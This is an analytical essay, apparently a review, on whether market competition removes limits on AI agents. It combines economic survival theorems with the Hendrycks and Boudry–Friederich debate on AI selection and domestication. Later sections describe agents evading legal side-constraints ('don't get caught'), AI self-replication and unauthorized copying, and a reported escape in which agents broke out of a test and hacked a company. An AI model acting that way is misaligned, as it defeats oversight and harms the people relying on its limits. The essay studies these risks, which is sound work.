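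The owners might equally find a cheaper varnish that saves 60 cents a cabinet. Profit would rise to 90 cents, but the $1.00 limit would remain. A firm can see from low profits that something needs to change, but not which routine is at fault, so a costly limit can survive several searches if the firm keeps finding savings elsewhere. The firm is most likely to remove the limit when that is the easiest saving to notice, or when a rival's better result clearly shows that the limit is the problem.

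If the price keeps falling, Alder will run out of other savings, but whether it keeps falling depends on Alder's rivals. If every cabinet maker had been content with 50 cents a cabinet and a $1.00 hinge, the price might never have fallen far enough for Alder's owners to start looking.

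## The theorems: when maximizers win and when they fail

Alder can keep paying $1.00 for hinges as long as Birch's growth does not push down the price of cabinets. Blume and Easley analysed how growing firms affect one another when every price can change, including the prices of wood and labour. They proved that the more profitable firm wins under certain conditions, but also found economies in which the more efficient firms disappear.

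### Growth from reinvested profits

In their model, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow and can save only by investing in his own firm. Each year the owner receives revenue from last year's production, spends part of it on himself and uses the rest to buy inputs. The firm follows its decision rule to turn those inputs into goods, which it sells the following year.

Two numbers decide the outcome. One is the owner's discount factor, β, which measures patience. An owner with a β of 0.95 counts next year's consumption at 95 percent of this year's. The other is the firm's marginal return, R, which is the revenue that the last dollar invested brings in a year later. Let *k* be Alder and *h* be Birch. Blume and Easley's Theorem 3.1 is that Alder's share of all invested capital shrinks to zero, and so does its owner's consumption, if

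∏ (βₖRₖ / βₕRₕ) → 0,

where the product runs over all the years so far and R can differ from year to year. If Alder's βR is 1 percent below Birch's every year, the product is 0.99 after one year, 0.37 after a hundred and practically zero after a thousand. A bad decade does Alder no lasting harm if later years make up for it.

The proof depends on how owners save. Each owner invests until a dollar spent today is worth as much to him as the R dollars, discounted by β, that he could have next year. If βR stays higher for Birch's owner, he has more reason to postpone spending, so his consumption keeps rising relative to that of Alder's owner. Because he can't consume more than the economy produces, this can continue only if the consumption of Alder's owner falls toward zero. Alder's owner runs the firm down on purpose, because that is his best plan given its poor returns.

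The theorem requires two technical conditions. The value of a little more of any good must rise without limit as people's consumption of it approaches zero, and the marginal return on a firm's investment must be well defined and not vanish when the investment is very small. The model also assumes that owners foresee prices correctly.

A conclusion about profit maximizers needs further assumptions. Birch is sure to displace Alder if five conditions hold. Their owners are equally patient, and Birch maximizes profit with the capital it has. Birch's revenue from any given investment is never lower than Alder's, and it is higher by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often. Without that minimum percentage, the gap might shrink so fast that Alder survives. Finally, Alder's revenue is concave in the amount it invests, which means that each extra dollar brings in no more than the dollar before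 it.

Concavity matters because profitability is an average return, while an owner's decision to invest depends on the return on the next dollar. Suppose Birch gets back $1.08 on every dollar. Alder invests $100,000 and gets back $104,000, but its agent wastes small budgets and uses large ones well, so one more dollar would bring back $1.12. Alder is less profitable, but its owner has more reason to invest than Birch's, so the theorem no longer predicts that Alder will disappear. The concavity condition might fail in markets for AI agents with convex returns.

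Patience can also make up for a poor decision rule. Suppose Alder's owner has a discount factor of 0.99 and earns 5 percent, while Birch's owner has a discount factor of 0.95 and earns 8 percent. With the logarithmic utility that Blume and Easley use in their examples, each owner reinvests a fraction β of revenue, where β is the discount factor. Alder's capital then grows by a factor of 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395 a year and Birch's by 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026. If the returns stay the same, Birch's size relative to Alder's falls by 73 percent over a century. So even where the theorem applies, Alder's type of agent may spread because its owners are thrifty.

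Competition can't eliminate the sole producer of a good that people need, however badly it runs its business. If Alder were the only maker of kitchen cabinets, cabinet prices would rise as its output fell, until even Alder's decision rule earned a high return.

Blume and Easley's firms take prices as given. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* points out that a firm with market power can improve its relative position by hurting its rivals. Suppose Alder and Birch are the only two cabinet makers, each cabinet costs $100 to make, and the price is $1,000 minus $10 for every cabinet the two sell in a week. If each makes 30 a week, each earns $9,000, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If Alder makes 40 anyway, the price falls from $400 to $300. Alder's profit drops to $8,000, but Birch's drops to $6,000, so in a long slump Birch would probably fail first. Schaffer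 called such behaviour spiteful, and it works only if a firm is large enough to move the price.

### When prices never settle

Blume and Easley proved that if the economy reaches a steady state in which each technology is used by at least one profit-maximizing firm, that state is the textbook competitive equilibrium. But the economy may never reach a steady state.

Their simplest case has two firms that buy the same input and make two goods, such as worktops and cabinets. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 worktop and 0.1 cabinets, and firm 2 makes 0.001 worktops and 1 cabinet. Both maximize profit. A number *r*, always below 1, describes how willing buyers are to swap one good for the other. When *r* is close to 1, buyers treat the goods as nearly interchangeable. The further *r* falls below zero, the more they want a cabinet with every worktop. At *r* = −3, a 10 percent rise in the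 ratio of worktops to cabinets cuts the relative price of worktops by 32 percent.

If *c* is firm 1's share of all capital this year, its share next year is

*c* × (*x*ʳ⁻¹ + 0.1*y*ʳ⁻¹) / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ),

where *x* = *c* + 0.001(1 − *c*) is the output of worktops and *y* = 0.1*c* + (1 − *c*) is the output of cabinets. At *r* = −3, the equilibrium share is 53 percent. If firm 1 starts at 50 percent, its share in the next four years is 61, 39, 84 and 36 percent.

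The swings grow because each year's capital comes from the previous year's revenue. When worktops are slightly scarce, their price is high and firm 1 earns a lot, so it makes too many worktops the next year. Buyers who already have enough worktops for their cabinets will take more only at a very low price. Firm 1 then loses much of its capital, while firm 2 does well and makes too many cabinets the year after. This can happen even if nobody misjudges the market, because the owner of firm 1 can see the glut coming but has nowhere else to put his savings.

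Above *r* = −1.49 the swings die out and the economy settles at the equilibrium. Between −1.49 and −2.22 it alternates between two states forever, and between −2.22 and −2.44 it repeats a cycle of four. As *r* falls further, the cycles keep doubling in length until the economy moves chaotically, with firm 1's share of capital ranging from about 20 percent to almost 100 percent.

In this two-firm economy the mix of goods is wrong, but neither firm wastes any input. Blume and Easley then added two firms with inferior technology. From one unit of input, firm 3 makes 0.9 worktops and 0.15 cabinets, and firm 4 makes 0.3 and 0.7. Splitting the input between firms 1 and 2 can always do better than either. For example, if a third of it goes to firm 1 and the rest to firm 2, each unit yields 0.37 worktops and 0.70 cabinets, which beats firm 4's output.

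When *r* is above −1.71, firms 3 and 4 disappear, as Friedman would expect. Firm 4 survives once *r* falls below about −1.78. Below about −7.64, only the two inefficient firms remain. At *r* = −8, their shares of capital alternate between two values, and the equations give the following changes in a small amount of capital placed in each firm.

| Firm | Worktops and cabinets per unit of input | Year when worktops are cheap | Year when cabinets are cheap | Both years together |
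|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 and 0.10 | × 0.49 | × 2.01 | × 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.05 and 1.00 | × 1.81 | × 0.31 | × 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.90 and 0.15 | × 0.55 | × 1.82 | × 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 and 0.70 | × 1.35 | × 0.74 | × 1.00 |

Firms 1 and 2 lose more in bad years than they regain in good ones. Firms 3 and 4 make a more even mix of goods, so the price swings hurt them less. In a similar economy that started with only the inefficient firms, an entrepreneur who brought in firm 1's better technology also lost his money, even when he began with a third of all capital.

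All four firms maximize profit with the technology they have, so the example is about inefficient technology. But Blume and Easley note that the numbers would be the same if firms 3 and 4 had efficient technology and followed poor decision rules. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no single firm beats firm 4 every year. The right combination of firms 1 and 2 does, but nobody coordinates them. If the two merged and divided their capital sensibly, firms 3 and 4 would vanish.

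The result holds only if buyers are extremely unwilling to substitute. At *r* = −7.64, a 10 percent rise in the ratio of worktops to cabinets cuts the relative price of worktops by 56 percent, and few real goods are such close complements. The result also does not help Alder, which makes the same product as Birch in the same way. A fall in the price of cabinets hurts both firms, and Birch still pays four cents less than Alder for each hinge.

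### Why growth matters more than expected profit

Firm 1 disappears while firm 4 survives, even though firm 1's capital grows by 25 percent a year on a simple average of good and bad years and firm 4's grows by only about 4 percent. This can happen because reinvested gains and losses multiply. A firm whose capital doubles one year and halves the next is back where it started, although its average growth was 25 percent a year.

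J. L. Kelly published the betting version of this idea in 1956. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on something that happens 60 percent of the time. Staking everything gives the highest expected profit, an average gain of 20 percent per bet, but the chance of still having any money after ten bets is 0.6 percent. Staking half gives an average gain of 10 percent, but the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 3 percent per bet. Staking a fifth gives the best long-run growth, about 2 percent per bet. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake with the highest expected growth rate, which is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth.

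A casino gambler faces fixed odds, whereas investors in a market set the odds by trading with one another. In 1992 Blume and Easley proved that selection still depends on growth rates. In their later summary, a trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth in share of wealth eventually owns everything. One such rule is to save at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and divide the savings among assets according to the true probabilities that they will pay.

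Suppose it rains in 60 percent of periods and traders can buy claims that pay out in either rain or dry weather. Ann puts 60 percent of her savings on rain and 40 percent on dry weather, while Bob splits his evenly. Whatever the claims cost, rain multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and dry weather multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Her relative wealth grows by about 2 percent a period on average, so if they start with equal wealth, she is typically more than 50 times as rich as Bob after 200 periods. But if Ann saves 90 percent of her wealth each period and Bob saves 95, Bob gains about 3 percent a period on her and eventually holds almost all their combined wealth, despite knowing less about the weather.

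Rational behaviour therefore does not guarantee survival. A trader with correct beliefs can have sensible reasons to take more or less risk than the Kelly rule prescribes, and may lose everything to someone who follows a rule that no rational person would choose.

The theorem about firms leaves out chance, but Blume and Easley conjectured that in an uncertain economy, selection would favour firms whose decision rules give the highest expected logarithm of revenue. If so, some limits on an AI agent could help a firm displace its rivals. When growth varies modestly from year to year, long-run growth is roughly the average growth rate minus half the variance. Suppose Birch, whose unrestricted agent sometimes buys a bad batch of hinges, grows 5 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Alder averages 4 percent because it buys from approved suppliers, but its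 standard deviation is 5 points. Birch's long-run growth is then about 3.0 percent and Alder's about 3.9. A limit that lowers profit by the same amount every year has no such advantage.

### Investors with wrong beliefs

Friedman made an exception for badly run firms that survive on outside money. How long such firms last depends on whether their investors keep their wealth.

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved a result that favours Friedman. Blume and Easley summarize it along with their 2006 extension. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event, and everyone is equally patient, then only investors with correct beliefs keep any wealth in the long run, provided such investors exist. Investors with wrong beliefs trade away their claims on futures they consider impossible, and one of those futures happens. Attitudes to risk make no difference. The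 result can fail if markets are incomplete. Optimists may bid up an asset's price so far that investors with correct beliefs sensibly save less and spend more now, and eventually lose their wealth. Norman objects that both proofs take the economy's true path as given, which is a serious restriction wherever people's expectations influence what happens.

In their 2002 article, Blume and Easley had already added investors to their model of firms. If every investor forecasts correctly, investors fund only the most profitable firms, and non-maximizers never open. Blume and Easley found little support for the market selection hypothesis in this result, because it leaves no non-maximizers for competition to eliminate.

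They then made one investor mistaken and added a wasteful cabinet maker to the economy of worktops and cabinets. This firm produces only 80 percent as much as firm 2 from the same input. The mistaken investor always puts 87.5 percent of his savings into the worktop maker and the rest into the wasteful firm. The other investor expects equilibrium prices, as in the textbook model. Unless this second investor starts with more than 99.94 percent of all wealth, he never gets all of it. His share keeps moving between about 38 and 71 percent, and the wasteful firm receives new money every year.

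The mistaken investor survives because his errors partly offset each other. The other investor puts too little money into worktops, so worktops are scarce and earn high returns. The mistaken investor has most of his money in them, and his earnings there cover his losses on the wasteful firm.

This example depends on a rule that Blume and Easley chose for dividing the second investor's money, and they say that similar rules can lead to the textbook outcome. The mistaken investor would also lose if the other investor could always forecast prices correctly, including the effects of everyone else's mistakes, at least when both have logarithmic utility and the same patience. Blume and Easley doubt that anyone in real markets is so well informed. Their result therefore leaves open the possibility that investors will keep funding unprofitable firms, including AI companies, indefinitely.

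### Why paying out too much cash is fatal

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner argued in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that profit maximizers are the firms least likely to survive. In their model, a firm has a cash reserve and random earnings, and it fails when the reserve reaches zero. The owner decides when to withdraw money, and a profit-maximizing owner chooses the withdrawals with the highest expected discounted total. Dutta and Radner considered defining profit as earnings rather than withdrawals, but a firm that maximized discounted earnings would never pay its owners anything.

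Cash reserves protect a firm against a run of losses, but the first $100,000 protects it much more than the tenth $100,000. Above some level, an extra dollar is worth more paid to the owner than kept in the firm. A maximizer withdraws everything above that level and nothing below it, so a bad enough run of losses can always use up its reserve. Each time the reserve reaches that level, there is some chance that it will fall to zero before it gets back. The chance may be small, but the firm takes it repeatedly and eventually fails.

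Dutta and Radner's formulas show how long this might take. If the firm earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, and the interest rate is ρ, the ceiling is

*b*\* = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ),

where θ and −λ are the two solutions of ½*sz*² + *mz* − ρ = 0. Take a cabinet maker that earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its ceiling is about $840,000, and from there it lasts about 120 years on average. At 10 percent the owner is in more of a hurry, the ceiling is about $570,000, and the firm lasts about 28 years.

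A firm that starts with a reserve of *y* and pays its owners a steady amount *w*, smaller than its average earnings, survives forever with probability 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*). If the cabinet maker starts with $840,000 and pays out $50,000 a year, it has an 88 percent chance of never failing. But at 5 percent interest, the expected payments are worth only about $0.94 million today, compared with $2 million under the maximizing policy, because much of the money stays in the reserve and is never paid to the owner.

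Dutta and Radner argue that such a cautious firm can still attract investors, because investors require only the going rate of return and a good business can pay more than that. Suppose investors can get payments worth $1.20 today for every dollar they invest, and Alder's workshop could generate $1.50. Alder's founder can pay investors their $1.20 and leave the other 30 cents in the firm as a cushion. Only businesses that could barely pay the going rate have to maximize profit to get funded.

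The reply fails if anyone can copy the best business instantly and without limit. Investors would then put all their money into copies run by maximizers, and Alder would get none. If copying takes any time at all, Dutta and Radner's conclusion holds again. A rival can copy a prompt in minutes, but copying the firm that uses it would take much longer.

When new firms keep entering, non-maximizers that never fail accumulate, while maximizers eventually fail and are replaced. After a long enough time, almost all surviving firms are therefore non-maximizers, but this can take centuries. Suppose that each year 100 new maximizers enter, which last 28 years on average, along with five non-maximizers that never fail. The number of maximizers settles at about 2,800, and the non-maximizers take 560 years to reach that number.

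The argument also depends on whether a good business can raise money after bad luck. If its owner can do so cheaply each time the reserve runs out, the firm survives. Dutta and Radner answer that refinancing probably becomes more expensive with each crisis, so the owner eventually gives up. That seems reasonable for a firm that has run out of cash five times, but less so for one that has run out once in a century.

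The maximizer fails because its owner takes out too much cash. A firm could buy hinges as cheaply as Birch does and still keep a large reserve, so this result is not evidence against Birch's purchasing agent. Dutta and Radner's firms also don't compete for customers, so each one fails through its own bad luck and never because a rival undercut it. Blume and Easley's theorem covers competition for customers but leaves out luck. The two results are compatible, but neither fully describes a market with both competition and luck.

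The cautious owners in the model seem to have real counterparts. In *Survival Versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave people in a laboratory a randomly changing cash reserve and let them decide when to withdraw money. They moved decisively toward the most profitable policy when it also gave them a high chance of survival, but kept hoarding more cash than was profitable when profit and survival conflicted sharply. Oprea designed the experiment so that ordinary risk aversion could not explain the hoarding, and he attributes it to a widespread bias toward survival. If business owners share that bias, the market contains many firms of the kind that Dutta and Radner expect to last.

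Counting the surviving firms can still mislead us about which firms hold the wealth. Dutta and Radner cite a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms do compete for customers. Firms that care only about survival become the majority, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. If the cabinet industry ended up that way, most firms might run agents like Alder's, but a hinge supplier would get most of its orders from agents like Birch's.

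## Two views of AI: competition removes limited agents, or buyers keep agents limited

Unlike the firms in Blume and Easley's theorem, a real firm can replace its AI agent in an afternoon. The future of limited agents therefore depends more on which agents people copy, and why, than on which firms go bankrupt. Some writers on AI expect competition to spread agents with few limits whether or not anyone wants that. Others reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and can keep choosing obedient systems.

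Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, comes closest to addressing limited agents when he compares agents under strong and weak constraints. The other authors discuss selection on AI systems in general, mostly whether it will make them selfish or hard to control.

### Why Hendrycks expects limits to erode

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from Lewontin's three principles and argues that AI agents will satisfy all of them. Agents will vary, because companies, armies and private users want them for different jobs and will customize them. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers build on what they have, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and data that worked before. Some agents will spread more than others, because buyers prefer them and competitors imitate them. He cites the web browser as a precedent. Microsoft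 once made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but users left as it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

Hendrycks thinks the second principle, which he calls retention, is easily met, since any similarity between one version and the next will do. That is enough for selection to have some effect, but it does not settle which way the population moves. The Price equation, which he cites, separates the two effects:

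*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the last term is the effect of changes people make while copying.

Suppose half of all purchasing agents have a spending cap, and firms make 102 copies of uncapped agents for every 98 copies of capped ones. Selection alone cuts the capped share from 50 to 49 percent in one generation of software. But if a vendor's default settings also add a cap to 3 percent of the uncapped agents at each update, the capped share rises to 50.5 percent. Selection is also weaker when most agents are alike. If 95 percent of agents had a cap, the same copying rates would reduce that share by only about a fifth of a percentage point in one generation.

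His most relevant point about limited agents concerns what he calls side-constraints, which are rules an agent must respect while it pursues its goal. He expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one told never to break it. The looser agent can do everything the stricter one can, and sometimes has a profitable option that the stricter one lacks.

Suppose a rule requires Birch to test each shipment of imported hinges. Skipping the test saves $5,000 but carries a one in ten chance of a $30,000 fine, so Birch gains $2,000 a shipment on average by skipping it. An agent that never breaks the law forgoes that money. If the government doubles the fine, skipping the test loses $1,000 on average. A well-informed agent that maximizes profit would then comply too, and the agent that never breaks the law would no longer be at a disadvantage.

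In a story that Hendrycks labels hypothetical, some less responsible companies choose weaker side-constraints on purpose. Others check their agents' work closely at first, but after months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They then move on to vaguer instructions, such as asking for a whole marketing campaign, and give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that the agents can do the work. Companies that hold back from these changes lose ground to their competitors in the story.

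### The argument for bounded agents, assembled

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish. A narrower argument about bounded agents can use most of the same premises. It is a construction, not his own statement:

1. Firms run agents with different limits.
2. A firm that expands takes its agent's limits with it, and other firms copy the agents that earn the most.
3. A limit rules out some profitable actions, so of two equally skilled agents, the more limited one earns less.
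4. Some firms are able and willing to do without the limit.
5. Agents without the limit therefore become more common, even if every firm would prefer a market in which all of them kept it.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because extra options are harmless only to an agent that always picks the best one, and real agents misjudge. If Birch's agent believes that the chance of a fine is one in twenty when it is one in ten, it will skip the test even after the government doubles the fine. It expects to gain $2,000 a shipment but loses $1,000, so a flat ban on skipping tests would leave Birch with more money.

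A limit can also change how other people behave. Hadfield and Koh recall the classic result that bargainers often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. If a supplier knows that Alder's agent cannot pay more than $1.00, it may settle for $1.00 when it would otherwise have held out for $1.03. This works only if the supplier believes the limit is real and has no better customer.

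So the construction applies only to limits that cost a firm more than they save it. These probably include rules that protect outsiders at the firm's expense, but may not include a spending cap that protects the firm from its own agent.

### Buyers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, published online in September 2024, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. On this account, a species is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and it goes feral when it escapes that control. House cats count as half-domesticated at best because most choose their own mates.

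The two philosophers accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But his conclusion that selfishness will spread depends on a narrower meaning, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. The philosophers wrote in 2024 that people fully controlled which AI systems reached the market, and that GPT-4 had not produced GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They argued that a system that showed signs of deceit or power-seeking would be less likely to have successors, because its developers would try to weed it out.

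The criticism succeeds against the inference from selection to selfishness, though the two sides also define "selfish" differently. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish only if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. If Birch's hinge agent spreads from firm to firm by replacing purchasing clerks, it may be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but that does not make it selfish in Boudry and Friederich's.

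Boudry and Friederich take up the harder question of whether breeders stay in charge under competition. Competition can produce results that no competitor intended, so the people choosing AI systems might together breed something that none of them would have chosen. They answer with historical examples. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competing operators would neglect safety.

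These cases show that competition need not erode safety. But Boudry and Friederich say this holds only if customers' wishes, regulation and liability law reward safety. Airline passengers have a reason to care about safety because they are on the plane. Someone buying a kitchen cabinet is unlikely to know which agent bought the hinges, and has little reason to pay more because that agent asked a person before signing the contract. Nuclear power is a better precedent for rules that customers can't see, since regulators impose its safety rules on every operator. But some analysts whom Boudry and Friederich cite believe those rules became excessive and held the industry back. If so, nuclear power as a whole may have lost business to other sources of energy, even though no operator lost business to a laxer competitor.

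They also discuss two ways AI differs from aircraft and reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich admit that both differences make AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why either would favour selfishness. They may be right, but their argument is less reassuring about whether AI agents will stay limited, because regulators can't require limits on uses they can't foresee.

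### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They accept the distinction between breeding and blind selection. In their "breeder" scenario people decide which systems reproduce, and in their "ecosystem" scenario selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the criteria. They doubt that breeding is safe. A figure from the paper, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reproduces, contrasts farmers, who bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, with AI developers, who will probably breed for cognitive capacity, which may erode control.

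In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of a PNAS commentary, Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that the programs are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. The contrast with farm animals is also too simple, because breeders selected directly for control whenever they got rid of an aggressive dog.

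Chess programs are good evidence that skill does not automatically bring a wish to dominate, but they are poor evidence about whether AI agents will stay limited. A chess program can only move pieces on a board, and a stronger program has no use for any other power. A purchasing agent, however, becomes more valuable as its owner lets it contact more suppliers and sign larger contracts, so the owner has a reason to loosen its limits as it improves, even if the agent has no desires of its own.

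Müller and his co-authors also argued that the breeding analogy presumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an open model. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops had thousands of breeders with no central plan. The breeders wanted different things, so dogs did not converge on one type. But competing firms differ less in what they want than dog owners do. Two cabinet makers may disagree about whether an agent should be chatty or terse, but both want cheap hinges. Having many breeders does not produce variety if they all select for the same thing.

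The three authors come closest to discussing market competition when they point out that selection happens in stages. A developer may select for docility, and then platforms select for engagement, adversaries for offensive capability, and markets for speed of release over safety. Boudry grants this but answers that the resulting harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes, and not from blind evolution. That defends his claim about where selfishness comes from, but it concedes that deliberate human choices can remove the limits on bounded agents, as would happen if a developer sold an agent with a cap and most customers removed the cap.

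People may also remove a limit unintentionally. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which both sides discuss, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests. Suppose Alder's software company used the same method to improve a purchasing agent and scored each version only by the money it saved. A version that ignored the approved list would often score higher, so the company would end up selecting agents without that rule, even though it fully controlled which versions were reproduced. Pilgrim and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated market, where accuracy collapsed when answers were priced only by length.

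A breeder also has to be able to see the trait being selected. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. If an agent respects its limits in 10,000 independent test purchases, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that it breaks them less than about three times in 10,000. That rate would still allow up to about 300 violations in a million real purchases.

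In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testers will see only an AI's outward behavior, but replies that animal breeders worked that way for thousands of years. Breeders could judge a dog's temper because it shows every day. Their success is therefore reassuring about traits that appear often, but much less so about traits that rarely show.

Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to copy themselves faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Hinge agents don't copy themselves as these machines do, but the model still identifies a condition that the breeding view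 needs, which is that buyers can tell which agents they are getting.

Biologists dispute how much humans controlled domestication. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) object to the common view of domestication as a human achievement and argue that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions. If some animals became domestic without anyone planning it, the history of domestication is weaker evidence that deliberate choice will keep AI obedient. Boudry and Friederich can answer that their argument depends on who controls reproduction now, not on how dogs were first domesticated.

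Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't attribute this to evolution, but they think it could make an ecosystem possible. Boudry thinks AI has so far been fully domesticated. One reader of his second essay objected, citing Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company. The incident shows that a limit on an agent's scope can fail while people are relying on it. It is not yet an example of selection, since the escape didn't lead anyone to copy those agents.

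Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how urgent the danger is. Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, while Boudry objects that the same kind of precaution delayed useful technologies such as nuclear power. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone can measure it. For purchasing agents, one measure might be the share of updates that a person approves before they take effect.

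### An obedient agent need not be a limited one

Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe. An army that breeds AI systems to be as lethal as possible has domesticated them, because it decides which ones to copy. Birch's hinge agent is also fully domesticated, since it follows instructions and its owner can switch it off, but it is barely bounded because it has no limit on whom it buys from.

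This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two views. Nearly every buyer wants an obedient agent, because one that ignores instructions is useless or dangerous to its owner. Market competition and human choice therefore usually both favour obedience. A profit-seeking buyer has no such reason to want a limit that mainly protects other people. In his essay defending domestication, Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that AI models score better on alignment tests over time and that commercial pressure has encouraged developers to build better alignment tools. This is some evidence that competition rewards good behaviour, but it does not show that competition rewards agents that pass up profitable deals.

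The breeding analogy also leaves out the effect of competition on the breeders. Someone who breeds gentle dogs as a hobby can continue even if fierce dogs sell for more, but a firm that insists on a limited agent must pay for that preference out of its profits. Suppose that half the capital in the cabinet industry belongs to firms that insist on capped agents and grows 4 percent a year, while the other half grows 5 percent. After 50 years, the firms with capped agents hold 38 percent of the capital. Their owners' preference now applies to a smaller part of the industry, even though none of them has changed his mind or lost control of an agent. This is Friedman's argument applied to the people who choose the agents, and outside money would weaken it in the same way.

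Selection inside firms can work against selection between them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses a version of the Price equation to add up both effects in companies that employ people and AI agents together. Suppose one of Birch's purchasing teams ignores the quality rules and saves $10,000, but a bad batch of hinges later costs the customer service department $50,000. If managers judge purchasing teams only by their savings, the other teams will copy its looser agent while Birch as a whole loses money to stricter firms. A company can therefore lose limits that would have been profitable to keep. Competition between companies favors keeping those limits, but only as fast as the losses affect the companies' growth.

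### Where the two views part

Hendrycks's argument requires the loose limits of successful agents to carry over to the agents that replace them. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is weaker in AI because developers borrow features from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. In a market, though, borrowing can strengthen selection, since Alchian expected imitation to be one of the main ways profitable behaviour spreads. But a firm that wants Birch's results might buy the same model and keep its own spending cap. Evidence is missing on which features firms copy from a successful agent.

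Hendrycks measures time in generations rather than years, and thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes. But market selection can go no faster than firms can tell from their profits which agent is better. If Alder updates its agent every day but needs a year to tell whether an update raised its profits, most of those 365 generations involve no selection on profit. If selection is slow, the breeding view is more plausible, because customers and regulators have more time to notice that limits are disappearing and respond.

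Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents available to beat their rivals. Where the best agent earns far more than the second best, even a limit that slightly reduces performance could lose a firm the top reward, so the pressure to remove it would be strong. This reasoning depends on the best agent usually winning. If several agents are nearly equal and luck determines which one wins, the winner may well have strict limits, and rivals who copy it will copy those limits too.

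Boudry and Friederich expect customers, courts and regulators to make unsafe systems unprofitable, while Hendrycks expects less limited agents to keep an advantage. In the example of the untested hinges, a $30,000 fine leaves the less limited agent more profitable, as Hendrycks expects, and a $60,000 fine makes it less profitable, as Boudry and Friederich expect, provided firms correctly judge their chance of being caught. Many limits on AI agents are not enforced by fines. Whether competition removes those limits depends on how much profit they sacrifice and whether anyone is willing to pay for them.

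## Whether successful AI agents are copied: the experiments

If Birch buys hinges cheaply because it employs an experienced buyer, even Birch may fail to reproduce the buyer's skill in a second factory. If the skill lies in an AI agent, Birch can run exact copies of the agent's prompt, permission file and model weights in ten factories. Heredity should therefore be stronger among AI agents than among firms.

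### What a copied agent brings with it

Winter's objection that a firm may not keep the rule that made it grow applies much less to AI agents, because they can be copied exactly. A prompt stays the same until someone edits it, and a firm that doubles in size can use it twice as often. The model that runs the prompt may still change. Pilgrim and colleagues note Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime, but if a vendor retires a model, firms that used it have to run their old prompts on a new one, which may behave differently.

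Copying between firms is harder. Harré observes that institutional knowledge passes from one generation to the next and between organizations. An agent's files pass down easily because their owner has them, but Birch has no reason to show its prompt to a competitor. A rival can buy the same model, but it won't get the instructions Birch added.

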